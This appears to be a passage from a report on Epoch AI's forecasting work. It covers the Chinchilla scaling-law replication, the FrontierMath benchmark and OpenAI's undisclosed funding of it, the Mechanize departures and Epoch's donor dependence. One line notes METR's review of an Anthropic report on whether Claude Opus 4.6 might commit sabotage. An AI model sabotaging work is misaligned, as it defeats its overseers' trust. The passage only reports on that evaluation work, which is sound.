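
Besiroglu, who coordinated the project, left for Mechanize soon after the release. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member described GATE as having more than forty inputs, a "clunky" solver and optional settings that could make the simulation especially unstable. For the article, Epoch AI tested whether Anthropic's Claude Code could rebuild the model's website from the paper. Claude Code produced a working site, but the site's predictions were very different from GATE's.

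Some of Epoch AI's newer economic research addresses narrower questions with more data. An October 2026 report listed in its *Economic impact of AI* traces chips through trade between industries and estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption in semiconductor supply. Another report from the same month is about how many AI agents could run on the chips shipped through 2027.

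Anton Korinek and Charles Jones, two economists who had given Epoch feedback on GATE, later worked on another model for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites GATE as one of several benchmarks for its most extreme scenario but doesn't build on GATE's equations. The newer model has no planner and does not separate compute from other capital. Users enter how much work AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it improves productivity. The starting values come from surveys and records of AI use.

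They describe three possible paths to 2030 without giving any of them a probability. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth in 2030. In the middle one, output in 2030 is 8 percent higher than it would have been without AI. In the extreme one, it is 32 percent higher and growing by 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five people in cognitive occupations is unemployed. GATE has no comparable unemployment figure, because its workers either change tasks instantly or never work again.

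Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks are slightly harder to substitute for one another than in GATE, and they leave out robots. Even so, the two models give growth rates of the same order for a similar amount of automation. In Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, AI is involved in about 30 percent of all work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15 percent a year, compared with more than 20 percent in GATE when AI can do 30 percent of tasks. The models differ more on timing. GATE's default run has 23 percent growth in 2027, while Korinek and colleagues reach 15 percent only in 2030, and only in that scenario.

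## Getting machine learning experts to check the work

The two people who reviewed GATE for Epoch were an economist and an AI safety researcher. Neither worked for a company that trains large models, yet those companies hold much of the knowledge about compute, data and methods that a forecaster needs. A reader can check in five ways how close a forecasting group is to people with that knowledge:

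| Form of contact | Open Philanthropy's analysts | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Skills on the staff: can the authors do the technical work themselves? | Degrees in engineering, philosophy and physics | More computer scientists and software engineers |
| Outside review: do other experts read the work before it is final? | Colleagues, technical advisers and some invited reviewers | Invited reviewers, and conference referees for some papers |
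| Joint authorship: do machine learning researchers put their names to it? | Rarely, since most reports had one author | Papers with researchers at MIT and Google DeepMind |
| Use by practitioners: do people who build or study models rely on it? | Mainly funders and other forecasters | Google DeepMind uses one method, and academics reuse data and code |
| Correction both ways: do forecasters and experts find each other's mistakes? | Critics found errors, often years later | Corrections in both directions, sometimes within weeks |

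Contact with machine learning experts has become closer since the work moved to Epoch, mainly because outsiders can now download much of its data and code and look for mistakes. But Epoch's staff still know far less about the leading models than the people who train them.

### Whose expertise counts

Machine learning experts can improve a forecast only if they know something the forecaster doesn't. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. In the resulting paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, they caution that their respondents "are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Someone who is good at building models may be bad at estimating how likely something is to happen by a given date, and may know little about the economic and political forces that also affect AI.

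The answers support this warning. One group estimated when AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and its combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. A second group considered nearly the same event, but for every occupation instead of every task, and its combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2116. The forecasts for every task also depended on the question's format. Researchers who gave a year for each of several probabilities put the 50 percent point 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each of several years put it 34 years away. Only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people.

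Respondents also expected AI to write a best-selling novel about twenty years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis three years after the survey.

Grace and colleagues still think AI researchers are among the people best placed to make educated guesses, because researchers know the technology and have watched it develop. Their knowledge is most useful to a forecaster on narrower questions where they can point to a specific mistake, such as what fraction of a chip's peak speed a training run achieves, or whether someone has fitted a scaling law correctly. A forecaster can ask them to check the inputs to a forecast without adopting their predicted dates.

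Open Philanthropy helped pay for the survey, and Grace and colleagues thank Cotra, Carlsmith and Sevilla for their help. Surveys let the funder hear from thousands of researchers at once, but respondents answered questions about the future rather than checking anyone's calculations.

### Who does the technical work

Epoch's founders were closer to machine learning than Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson had been. Sevilla had begun a doctorate in artificial intelligence, and Marius Hobbhahn was working on one in machine learning at Tübingen.

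The staff who followed have mostly technical backgrounds. According to the biographies in Besiroglu and colleagues' study of the Chinchilla scaling law, Matthew Barnett has a computer science degree from Berkeley, and Josh You studied computer science and mathematics at Carleton College and worked as a software engineer. Ege Erdil lists interests in mathematics, statistics and economics, and Tamay Besiroglu specializes in the economics of computing. None of the four mentions having trained a large model, but Epoch's staff do test new models on dozens of benchmarks, which takes some of the same engineering skills.

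Epoch can also lose expertise when people leave. Of those four, only You is still on the staff page. Besiroglu, who co-wrote Epoch's work on scaling laws, left for Mechanize.

Besides Neil Thompson, Epoch AI lists Daniel Kokotajlo and Miles Brundage among its advisers. Both used to work at OpenAI, mainly on governance and policy.

Open Philanthropy's analysts had access to more expertise than their own degrees suggest. When the funder made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that OpenAI researchers Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, were its technical advisers. Through such advisers, the funder was arguably closer to the people building leading models than Epoch is. But the advice was largely private, so readers could seldom tell which numbers an expert had checked.

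### What reviewers catch

At least three of Epoch's main papers have passed review at machine learning conferences. The 2022 study of training compute appeared at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks. In 2024, the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted the revised forecast of when training text will run out as a position paper. NeurIPS accepted the estimate of algorithmic progress in language models the same year. Referees at these conferences are usually researchers in the field, and the authors don't choose them.

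Most of Epoch's output never goes through this process, because a newsletter article or a one-chart data insight would be out of date by the time referees had read it. Epoch sometimes invites reviewers for longer work, as it did for GATE. Open Philanthropy had done the same when it published economists' comments on Davidson's report about explosive growth, so the practice came from Epoch's funder.

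Invited reviewers often already know the authors. In the paper on the Chinchilla scaling law, Besiroglu and colleagues thank six people for suggestions. They include Sevilla, Epoch's director, and Tom Adamczewski, now a senior research engineer there. A third, Eric Michaud, was more independent and had relevant knowledge, having co-written a theory of why scaling laws occur. Friendly reviewers can be very good at finding errors, but they may share the authors' assumptions about which questions matter.

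Conference referees judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions, but they seldom have the time or the data to repeat an analysis. DeepMind's paper on the Chinchilla scaling law passed review at NeurIPS in 2022 with a badly fitted formula, and Epoch's staff discovered the poor fit two years later.

### Recovering the Chinchilla data from a chart

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, studied how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. They trained more than 400 models with up to about 16 billion parameters, and analyzed the results in three ways. They looked at models of fixed size trained on varying amounts of text, then at models of varying size with the same compute. Finally, they fitted the formula

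error = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

with N for parameters and D for training tokens. Following their rule that both should grow in equal proportion, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter.

The formula is the most useful of the three results for forecasters because it predicts a model's error for any combination of model size and amount of training data. Epoch's staff had used DeepMind's constants for the formula in the Direct Approach, in research on the tradeoff between training and inference, and in an attempt to predict benchmark scores.

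Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat the fit using a scatter plot in the DeepMind paper. Each point was one model, with training compute on the horizontal axis, size on the vertical axis and error shown by color.

They converted the paper's PDF to SVG, a format that stores each shape's coordinates and color as text, and a short program read off each point. They used the positions of the axis labels to convert coordinates into compute and parameters. They got each point's error by matching its color to the chart's color scale, which had 256 shades and ran from 2 to 5, so each error was accurate to within about 0.01. The number of tokens follows from the compute and the number of parameters.

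They recovered data points for 245 of DeepMind's 400 or more training runs, then excluded five models that had very little training text for their size and unusually high errors, leaving 240. Including the five made the estimates less certain but didn't change the main conclusions.

### What was wrong with the published fit

The new fit gave noticeably different constants, especially for the effect of data:

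| Constant | As published in 2022 | Before rounding | Epoch's fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| a | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| b | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The published fit matched the recovered data poorly, and Epoch's constants matched it better for 90 percent of the models. The difference in constants alone would not show which fit was right.

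The formula with DeepMind's constants also contradicted the rest of DeepMind's paper. It gives an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, but DeepMind had used 20, a ratio its other two methods supported. With Epoch's constants, the formula gives about 20.

The third problem was that DeepMind's stated uncertainty was too small. DeepMind reported that the best model size grows with compute raised to an exponent between 0.454 and 0.455, where 0.5 would mean that model size and training data grow at the same rate. Besiroglu and colleagues' interval for the exponent was about fifty times wider. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval as narrow as DeepMind's would require about 2,500 times as many training runs, or about 600,000.

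Epoch published these findings in April 2024 without a full explanation. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the lead authors at DeepMind, then explained the rest on Twitter. The program that fits the constants adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the total mismatch with the data, and stops when further changes barely reduce it. DeepMind had averaged the mismatch over all the models instead of adding it up. The average was hundreds of times smaller than the sum, so each improvement looked negligible and the program stopped too early.

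The same mistake explains the narrow interval. DeepMind had measured its uncertainty with the bootstrap, but in each refit the program stopped close to its starting point, so the refits all gave nearly the same answer.

Epoch's staff also found more precise constants in comments that DeepMind had left in the paper's source files. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 makes the data term 13 percent too high for a model trained on 100 billion tokens, because D is so large. Rounding caused most of the mismatch between the published formula and the data, but the unrounded constants still fit clearly worse than Epoch's because of the early stop.

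Besiroglu and colleagues included both explanations in their revised paper of May 2024. The exchange had taken a month. Epoch found the error without DeepMind's data, and DeepMind's staff could explain it because they knew how they had run the program.

### What the correction changed

Developers who had followed the rule of 20 tokens per parameter were largely unaffected. But Besiroglu and colleagues wrote that many results based on the formula itself, including Epoch's own, might need revision.

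The Direct Approach shows how much this can matter. In the earlier example, a model had to get within 0.0058 nats per token of human text, which took about 10³⁴ FLOP with DeepMind's constants. With Epoch's constants, the same calculation gives about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, more than 150 times less. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the difference equals a little over two years of growth.

The corrected formula also has more decimal places than the data justify. The standard error of B is 1,293, more than half of B. For training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with the data.

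### Checking Epoch's numbers in turn

Epoch put its recovered data and code online, and the first challenge came within two weeks. Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a blog post, describes an attempt to extract the same points directly from the PDF. The values for compute agreed almost perfectly, but the model sizes differed by about 10 percent. The blogger concluded that Epoch had misjudged the height of the axis labels.

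Besiroglu replied that the chart line the blogger had relied on, which everyone took to mark 40 billion parameters, was actually at 39.5 or 39.6 billion. A second chart in DeepMind's paper showed it at 39.554 billion. On a logarithmic axis, an error that small at the top grows to about 10 percent for the smallest models. With the line at 39.554 billion, the 10 billion mark falls exactly where Epoch had placed it. The post still lists its "corrected" constants, but the evidence in it favors Epoch's original extraction. The choice of extraction also barely affects the constants, since b is 0.37 either way and a moves only from 0.35 to 0.33.

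Academics at Stanford and EPFL in Switzerland have since tested the result more thoroughly. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the sizes DeepMind's paper gives for all 50 models in its table differ from those calculated from the models' designs, by up to 15.2 percent. They ran Epoch's fitting code with three versions of the sizes. The constants hardly changed, and the best ratio stayed near 20.

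They then deliberately distorted the model sizes. Multiplying every size by the same number changed the recommended ratio but kept it constant as compute grew. Adding the same number of parameters to every model was worse, because it changes small models proportionally more than large ones and so bends the trend. Errors that vary with scale therefore matter more for extrapolation than errors that affect all models by the same proportion.

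Running a program to completion doesn't solve a harder problem, which is that formulas can fit the same data equally well and still give very different forecasts. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used four sets of scaling data, including the Chinchilla points that Epoch had recovered. For each set, they took the formula that the standard fitting procedure returns and searched for others that matched the data at least as well. They then extended the formulas to 300 times the largest training run in the data. Depending on the dataset, the resulting estimates of the compute a developer would need to reach a given error differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

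A finer search usually narrowed the disagreement, part of which arose because the standard procedure had missed the best fit. But in an artificial example, two formulas within 1 percent of the best fit still gave predictions that differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend that forecasters report the whole range of predictions from nearly equal fits. The Direct Approach extrapolates by much more than a factor of 300, so a single best fit is a weak basis for its compute requirement, whoever does the fitting.

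Frei works at Google DeepMind, which ran the Chinchilla experiments, and Mlodozeniec did the research as a student there. Two and a half years after the replication, they were using data that Epoch had read off one of the company's charts.

The funder's forecasts also drew corrections, but more slowly. Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress dates from 2020, and Crox did not compare it in detail with later measurements until 2025. Epoch now receives corrections from several sources. Gundlach and colleagues questioned its assumption that better methods save the same share of compute at every scale, and Kaplan disclosed that outsiders had overestimated the compute behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Kaplan's correction was less useful to Epoch than Borgeaud's because it did not include figures for individual models.

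### Working with Google DeepMind

Experts who co-author a paper share responsibility for its results, which is a stronger commitment than commenting on a draft. Samuel Albanie and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind co-authored the Rosetta Stone paper, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Their participation did not bring the company's private results into the paper. All the scores came from Epoch's own collection, which combines tests by its staff with results published by others. Ho and colleagues had to infer from those scores whether companies train their models for different strengths. Claude models did better than the formula predicted at fixing software bugs and worse on a test that involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic puts more effort into code and Google DeepMind into tasks with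 images. Google DeepMind's staff could presumably have answered the question for Gemini from the company's own records.

In a statement that Epoch AI published in January 2026, Shah said Google DeepMind had since adopted the method to understand the capabilities of its internal models, and that this informed a wide variety of decisions. Shah and colleagues were also trying to extend it to forecast dangerous capabilities, which Shah found promising but was not yet sure they would use.

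This is closer contact with a developer than the funder's reports led to. Google DeepMind can apply the method to unreleased models and see where it fails, which Epoch can't do. But Shah is a co-author, so the statement isn't an independent assessment of the method. It also gives no example of an error that the company found and reported back. Epoch published comments from nine other users alongside Shah's. None of them worked for a company that trains leading models, and most were in policy research.

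Researchers also use Epoch's forecasts to decide what to study. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* cites Epoch's 2022 estimate that high-quality English text would soon run out, and examines what developers should do then. Its experiments tested whether a model can learn from the same text several times. Epoch drew on this line of research in its 2024 revision, which counted repeated text toward the usable stock.

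### METR and the view from inside

Epoch has also built a benchmark with METR, whose staff have more experience of testing AI models on long tasks. Rein (2026) announced it in April in *MirrorCode*, as a project that METR had funded and helped to develop. A model has to rewrite an entire program without seeing the source code, and its version must produce exactly the same output, including on tests the model never sees. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes 25 target programs, from small Unix tools to biology software.

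According to The Decoder, most programming benchmarks allow a model $1 to $10 of computation per task, so a model could look incapable when it has only reached the spending limit. MirrorCode allows far more. One model worked on a single task for 19 days, at a cost of $2,600. When Epoch and METR released the full benchmark in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with a score of 56 percent, and every model failed the hardest tasks.

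For the benchmark, Epoch and METR could run models that anyone can pay to use. METR also sees material that companies don't publish. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. In May, METR (2026) criticized another Anthropic report, on the risks of AI that automates AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used its models. METR objected that the sample was small and the questions were too coarse, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had shared some of the unpublished evidence with METR, which tried to mark where that evidence had influenced its judgment.

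In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had access to Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speedup. Epoch had detected an earlier acceleration from public benchmark scores, but could not determine the cause from those scores.

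Epoch's distance from the companies is partly a choice. In June 2025, Epoch AI was considering testing models for AI companies before release. Sevilla thought this could help Epoch gain expertise and work closely with developers, but worried that secrecy agreements would prevent it from sharing what it learned. Testing under those agreements would do little for the people Epoch exists to inform, who otherwise get, in Sevilla's words, "only a limited and delayed view" of AI development.

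METR's November assessment shows that the worry was reasonable. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore cannot check much of the estimate, whereas a blogger could check Epoch's Chinchilla data in eleven days.

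## Staying independent of funders and AI companies

Donors support Epoch's research in general, and clients pay for particular projects. Nearly all the donations come from one funder with its own view of AI risk, and several clients are companies whose models Epoch tests.

### Donors and clients

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more. Nine of them came from Coefficient Giving:

| Date, according to Epoch | Amount | Purpose |
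|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | Worldview investigations |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public data center tracker |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
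| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

These grants total about $47.8 million, or 96 percent of the listed donations with a stated amount. The share was already 93 percent before October 2026.

Epoch dates the grant of $4,132,488 to April 2024, but Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025) lists a two-year grant of the same amount in February 2025. One may be the date of the decision and the other the date of the formal award. The choice of date affects Epoch's income for each year but not the total. Good Ventures makes its reason for the grant public by listing it under potential risks from advanced AI.

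All other listed donors have given about $2.2 million in total. The largest are the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave $646,000, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who gave $600,000. Both have long supported work on AI risk. Girish Sastry, who extended OpenAI's early analysis of training compute, gave $100,000 for robotics research.

Epoch publishes its clients' names but not what they paid. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have all paid Epoch for work, mostly on benchmarks and model tests. The investors Bridgewater Associates and Sequoia Capital have bought consultations or research. Government clients include the European Union's AI Office and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Epoch has also worked for EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, and for METR.

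A rough calculation suggests that client fees are a small part of Epoch AI's income. Epoch raised $10.3 million from donors and collaborators in 2025, and that year's listed donations total just under $10 million. If both figures cover the same money, only $300,000 to $400,000 is left for smaller donors, a grant of unstated size from Schmidt Sciences, and all 13 projects that clients commissioned. That seems low because Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so it may have counted some grants in other years.

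### OpenAI's role in FrontierMath

A benchmark is a poor measure of a model's ability if the model has already seen the answers. Epoch therefore built FrontierMath, which it announced in November 2024, from original problems that it kept private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. The first three tiers range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and a fourth, added in 2025, contains research-level problems. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, so a computer can grade it.

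More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for the first version. They signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to email the problems or work on them in shared online editors. In job advertisements, Epoch offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality. Many contributors believed that only Epoch would have the problems and run the tests.

OpenAI commissioned the FrontierMath benchmark, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI paid for 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch planned to hold back. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else and OpenAI's consent to disclose publicly who had paid.

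Epoch asked for that consent before the November announcement and received it shortly before December 20, the day OpenAI presented its o3 model. The model had solved 25.2 percent of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than about 2 percent. Epoch then added a one-sentence acknowledgment of OpenAI's support to the fifth version of its paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

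In January 2025 an Epoch contractor argued in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that contributors should have known before agreeing to the work that it might help OpenAI improve its models. Some might have refused, and others might have asked for more money, because people often accept less from a charity than from a company.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied in the comments that Epoch had made a mistake and should have made openness with contributors a condition of the deal. Besiroglu also wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the funder or its access to the data. The contract was only a partial excuse, since Epoch acknowledged in its clarification that the contract had let it tell contributors that an AI company was paying, as long as it did not name the company.

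Epoch's accounts of what it told contributors also differ. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch had told some of them about funding from an AI lab without naming the lab. In June, Sevilla wrote for Epoch that it had disclosed the relationship with OpenAI only to contributors who explicitly asked.

### What OpenAI could do with the problems

One worry was that OpenAI would train models on the answers. Besiroglu said the company had verbally agreed not to. Several readers wanted the promise in writing, but one contributor doubted this would help, since nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company kept it.

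OpenAI could also have benefited without training on the problems, by running experimental models on the benchmark and keeping whichever changes raised the score. Its competitors would not have had this advantage. OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese denied this too, writing that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. His denial is plausible for o3 because work on the problems had apparently begun only in about September 2024, but that timing is little evidence about later models.

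Critics also objected to how OpenAI had presented the result. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, quotes Gary Marcus, a well-known skeptic of the AI industry, who thought OpenAI had staged the presentation to make itself look closer to human-level AI than it was. Marcus wanted the company to disclose its business arrangements with Epoch and whether it had used the problems, directly or indirectly, in training.

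Epoch's main safeguard was a holdout set, a group of problems whose solutions it would not give to OpenAI. In his apology, Besiroglu described the set as though it already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch could not vouch for it yet. Nobody outside OpenAI had been able to check the score when the company announced it.

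According to Montti, Glazer promised to choose the holdout problems at random from a larger set and to test o3 on them without OpenAI having seen them. Random selection makes the comparison fair, because otherwise one set might be easier. But under Epoch's clarification, OpenAI received the text of all 50 holdout problems, and Epoch withheld only the solutions. A company with good mathematicians could work out at least some of those solutions itself.

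OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of the 48 private problems in FrontierMath's fourth tier, and Epoch kept the other 20 to itself as a holdout. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, solved eight problems over two runs, five of them from the holdout. It therefore solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had not seen and 11 percent of those it had. A model that had memorized answers should do better on the problems OpenAI had seen. Eight problems are too few for firm conclusions, and the comparison can't detect whether access to the problems helped OpenAI make the model better at mathematics in general, because that would raise its score on both groups.

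Epoch has also published results unfavorable to OpenAI, its client. Soon after the dispute, OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model solved 32 percent of FrontierMath with the help of a programming tool. In its own test, Epoch measured 11 percent. OpenAI had apparently let the model reason for far longer than ordinary users could, so its figure wasn't necessarily wrong. When GPT-5 Pro later beat a Google model by one problem on the fourth tier, Epoch pointed out that the lead was not statistically significant.

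### Errors in 42 percent of the problems

Keeping the problems private also made mistakes harder to find. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count, after human checks, was higher. On June 12 Epoch released a second version, with 135 of the original 350 problems corrected and another 12 removed. Only 12 of the remaining 338 are public. OpenAI commissioned work on the audit, according to the list of clients.

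For a year and a half, forecasters and journalists had been citing scores from FrontierMath, a test with errors in two of every five problems. Outsiders had almost no chance of noticing. Publishing the test would have exposed the errors sooner, but would also have let every company train on the answers.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which summarizes Epoch's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the models' rankings broadly similar. The rise is further weak evidence against memorization, because a model that had memorized the original answers would have repeated the wrong ones and lost points when Epoch corrected them.

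### Promises for later benchmarks

In June 2025 Sevilla conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' FrontierMath scores. For future benchmarks, Epoch promised to keep ownership and to offer AI companies equal access, by publishing the benchmark or selling access to any company that wanted it. It also promised to tell all contributors who was paying and to name the funders at release. FrontierMath's fourth tier did not meet the ownership and access promises, because OpenAI had already commissioned it.

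Epoch's next mathematics benchmark was the first real test of these promises. It consists of unsolved research problems whose proposed solutions can be checked by a computer program. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which announces a pilot with 14 problems, opens by naming Schmidt Sciences as the funder. It also commits Epoch to selling the checking programs on uniform terms and never exclusively. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch alone owns the full version, which it launched in July 2026.

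Epoch kept its word, and its rule allowed any company to buy the checking programs. But at launch only OpenAI had bought them, so companies did not have equal access.

The advantage matters less for open problems than it did for the original FrontierMath, because there is no answer key to leak. A solution is a discovery no matter how a company finds it, and buyers must tell Epoch and the mathematician who proposed the problem if they solve it.

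### Mechanize and Apollo Research

In April 2025, three months after apologizing for FrontierMath, Besiroglu announced a new company, Mechanize, with Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. A fourth Epoch employee left to join them. Between them, the three had written much of Epoch's work on the Direct Approach and GATE. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which AI models practice using a computer, handling long tasks, and coordinating with others. Its founders wanted to automate the whole economy as soon as possible, and described the world's wages, about $60 trillion a year, as their potential market. Their investors included Nat Friedman, who had paid for the FrontierMath pilot.

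Many people who worry about AI risk were angry. Donors had funded Epoch's research because they thought AI might be dangerous, and some of the staff would now use what they had learned to speed it up. *You Better Mechanize*, by the blogger thezvi, collected the reactions. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, found it jarring that people who had built evaluations as a public good were now trying to accelerate AI. Another commentator joked that Open Philanthropy was feeding its money to startups. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu "a traitor".

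It is less clear that the founders had broken any commitment. Tao Lin, who had known them for several years, recalled that they had discussed safety in good faith but had never seemed opposed to faster progress. Besiroglu denied that the founders had belonged to the AI safety community. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought Epoch had publicly presented safety as a priority, and pointed out that Sevilla had written only three months earlier that he took AI risks seriously.

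Sevilla stayed at Epoch, but his views had moved in a similar direction. In the discussion after the announcement, he wrote that he had become more skeptical of AI risk since co-founding Epoch and on balance favored faster development. He still worried that AI could concentrate power in a few hands. He stressed that these were his personal opinions and that his colleagues disagreed with one another.

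In a fuller reply in June, he wrote that Epoch was not an incubator for companies, but that it was natural for staff with different beliefs to leave and act on them. His other example was Marius Hobbhahn, who had left to start the safety organization Apollo Research. He added that Epoch might negotiate a fair price if former staff wanted to make money from work they had done there.

The comparison with Apollo Research is a good answer to anyone who suspects Epoch of steering its staff toward one side, but it doesn't answer the donors' complaint. For a donor who wants to reduce AI risk, the benefit of one researcher leaving for Apollo Research doesn't make up for the harm of another leaving for Mechanize. Still, donors got the research they paid for, and no employer can control what its staff do later.

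The founders of Mechanize disagree with their critics about how dangerous AI is. They did not expect AI that could fully replace a remote worker until between 2040 and 2045, which made hurrying seem less reckless to them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that AI safety advocates gave them no standard argument to respond to.

### Epoch's rules and its investments

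Epoch does not lobby or recommend policies. Its staff may explain a policy's consequences, such as how many developers a compute threshold would cover, and may give their own opinions. The organization is neutral on whether AI progress is good for the world. It will take on projects that speed up or slow down AI if their main purpose is to improve public understanding.

This neutrality would not have prevented either controversy, because it allowed Epoch to accept OpenAI's commission and to part amicably with the founders of Mechanize. The policy is mainly useful as a warning, since a mathematician who objects to advancing AI can now read it before agreeing to write problems, and a donor can read it before making a grant.

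Before accepting paid work, Epoch considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. A contract can still restrict an organization that is free to publish its findings. With FrontierMath, Epoch could report whatever scores it found, but OpenAI decided when readers would learn that OpenAI owned the test.

Epoch also promises to disclose research sponsorship and agreements that give companies access to data. That rule would have prevented the secrecy around FrontierMath, but only if Epoch had been willing to turn down a client that insisted on secrecy. About a month after Epoch released GATE, a model in which the best plan puts a fifth of world output into AI, two of its authors announced Mechanize, a company to automate work. The rule would not have helped in that case, because there was no outside sponsor to disclose. There is no evidence that their plans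 influenced the model, but readers would have wanted to know about them. Epoch could close this gap by asking authors to declare business plans related to their research.

Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. If AI advances quickly, those stocks should rise, and Epoch would have more money when it expects its work to matter most.

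It also gives Epoch a financial interest in the industry it measures. Epoch estimates Nvidia's sales, tracks new data centers and forecasts how long investment can keep growing, and its staff see the results before investors do. The policy doesn't include the size of the holdings or any restriction on trading before publication. If an outside manager chose the stocks and when to trade them, Epoch would keep most of the hedge and remove much of the conflict of interest.

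### Dependence on one donor

If Coefficient Giving stopped funding Epoch, Epoch could not stay close to its present size. The other listed donors' total gifts since 2022 would cover less than half of Epoch's 2025 spending. Many of those donors share Coefficient Giving's concern about AI risk, so larger gifts from them would make Epoch's income more secure without making its funders' views much more varied.

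A dominant funder can influence research without asking for a particular result. It can pay for the topics it cares about, and staff may hesitate to publish something that could put the next grant at risk. Two of Epoch's four board members are former analysts of its dominant funder, which uses Epoch's estimates in its own planning. Outsiders would find this influence hard to detect, because they can't see which studies Epoch decided not to do.

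The funder's behavior so far is reassuring. About 92 percent of its money has been general support, which Epoch can spend as it chooses. It made the October 2026 grant well after some of Epoch's staff had left to accelerate automation and Epoch's director had said publicly that he favored faster progress. A funder that demanded agreement about AI risk would probably have given less. At its 2025 rate of spending, Epoch could run on that grant alone for four and a half years, so it should have some freedom to displease the funder, though its costs are rising.

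### Dependence on the companies it measures

AI companies appear to give Epoch much less money than Coefficient Giving does, but Epoch's clearest known failure of independence involved one of them, OpenAI. OpenAI had power over Epoch because it owned the FrontierMath problems and could withhold permission to talk about them. A funder's share of Epoch's income is therefore a poor guide to the size of the conflict of interest.

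Other companies could gain similar power through access to unreleased models or the prospect of more work. Google DeepMind paid for *AI in 2030*, which argued that scaling would probably continue, a conclusion that suits a company increasing its investment in AI. Epoch had reached much the same view in 2024, before the commission, so Google DeepMind probably didn't determine the conclusion. Epoch has also reported poor results for paying clients. In 2025 xAI commissioned an evaluation of Grok 4, and the same year Epoch reported that Grok 4 Heavy lagged behind its rivals on the hardest FrontierMath problems.

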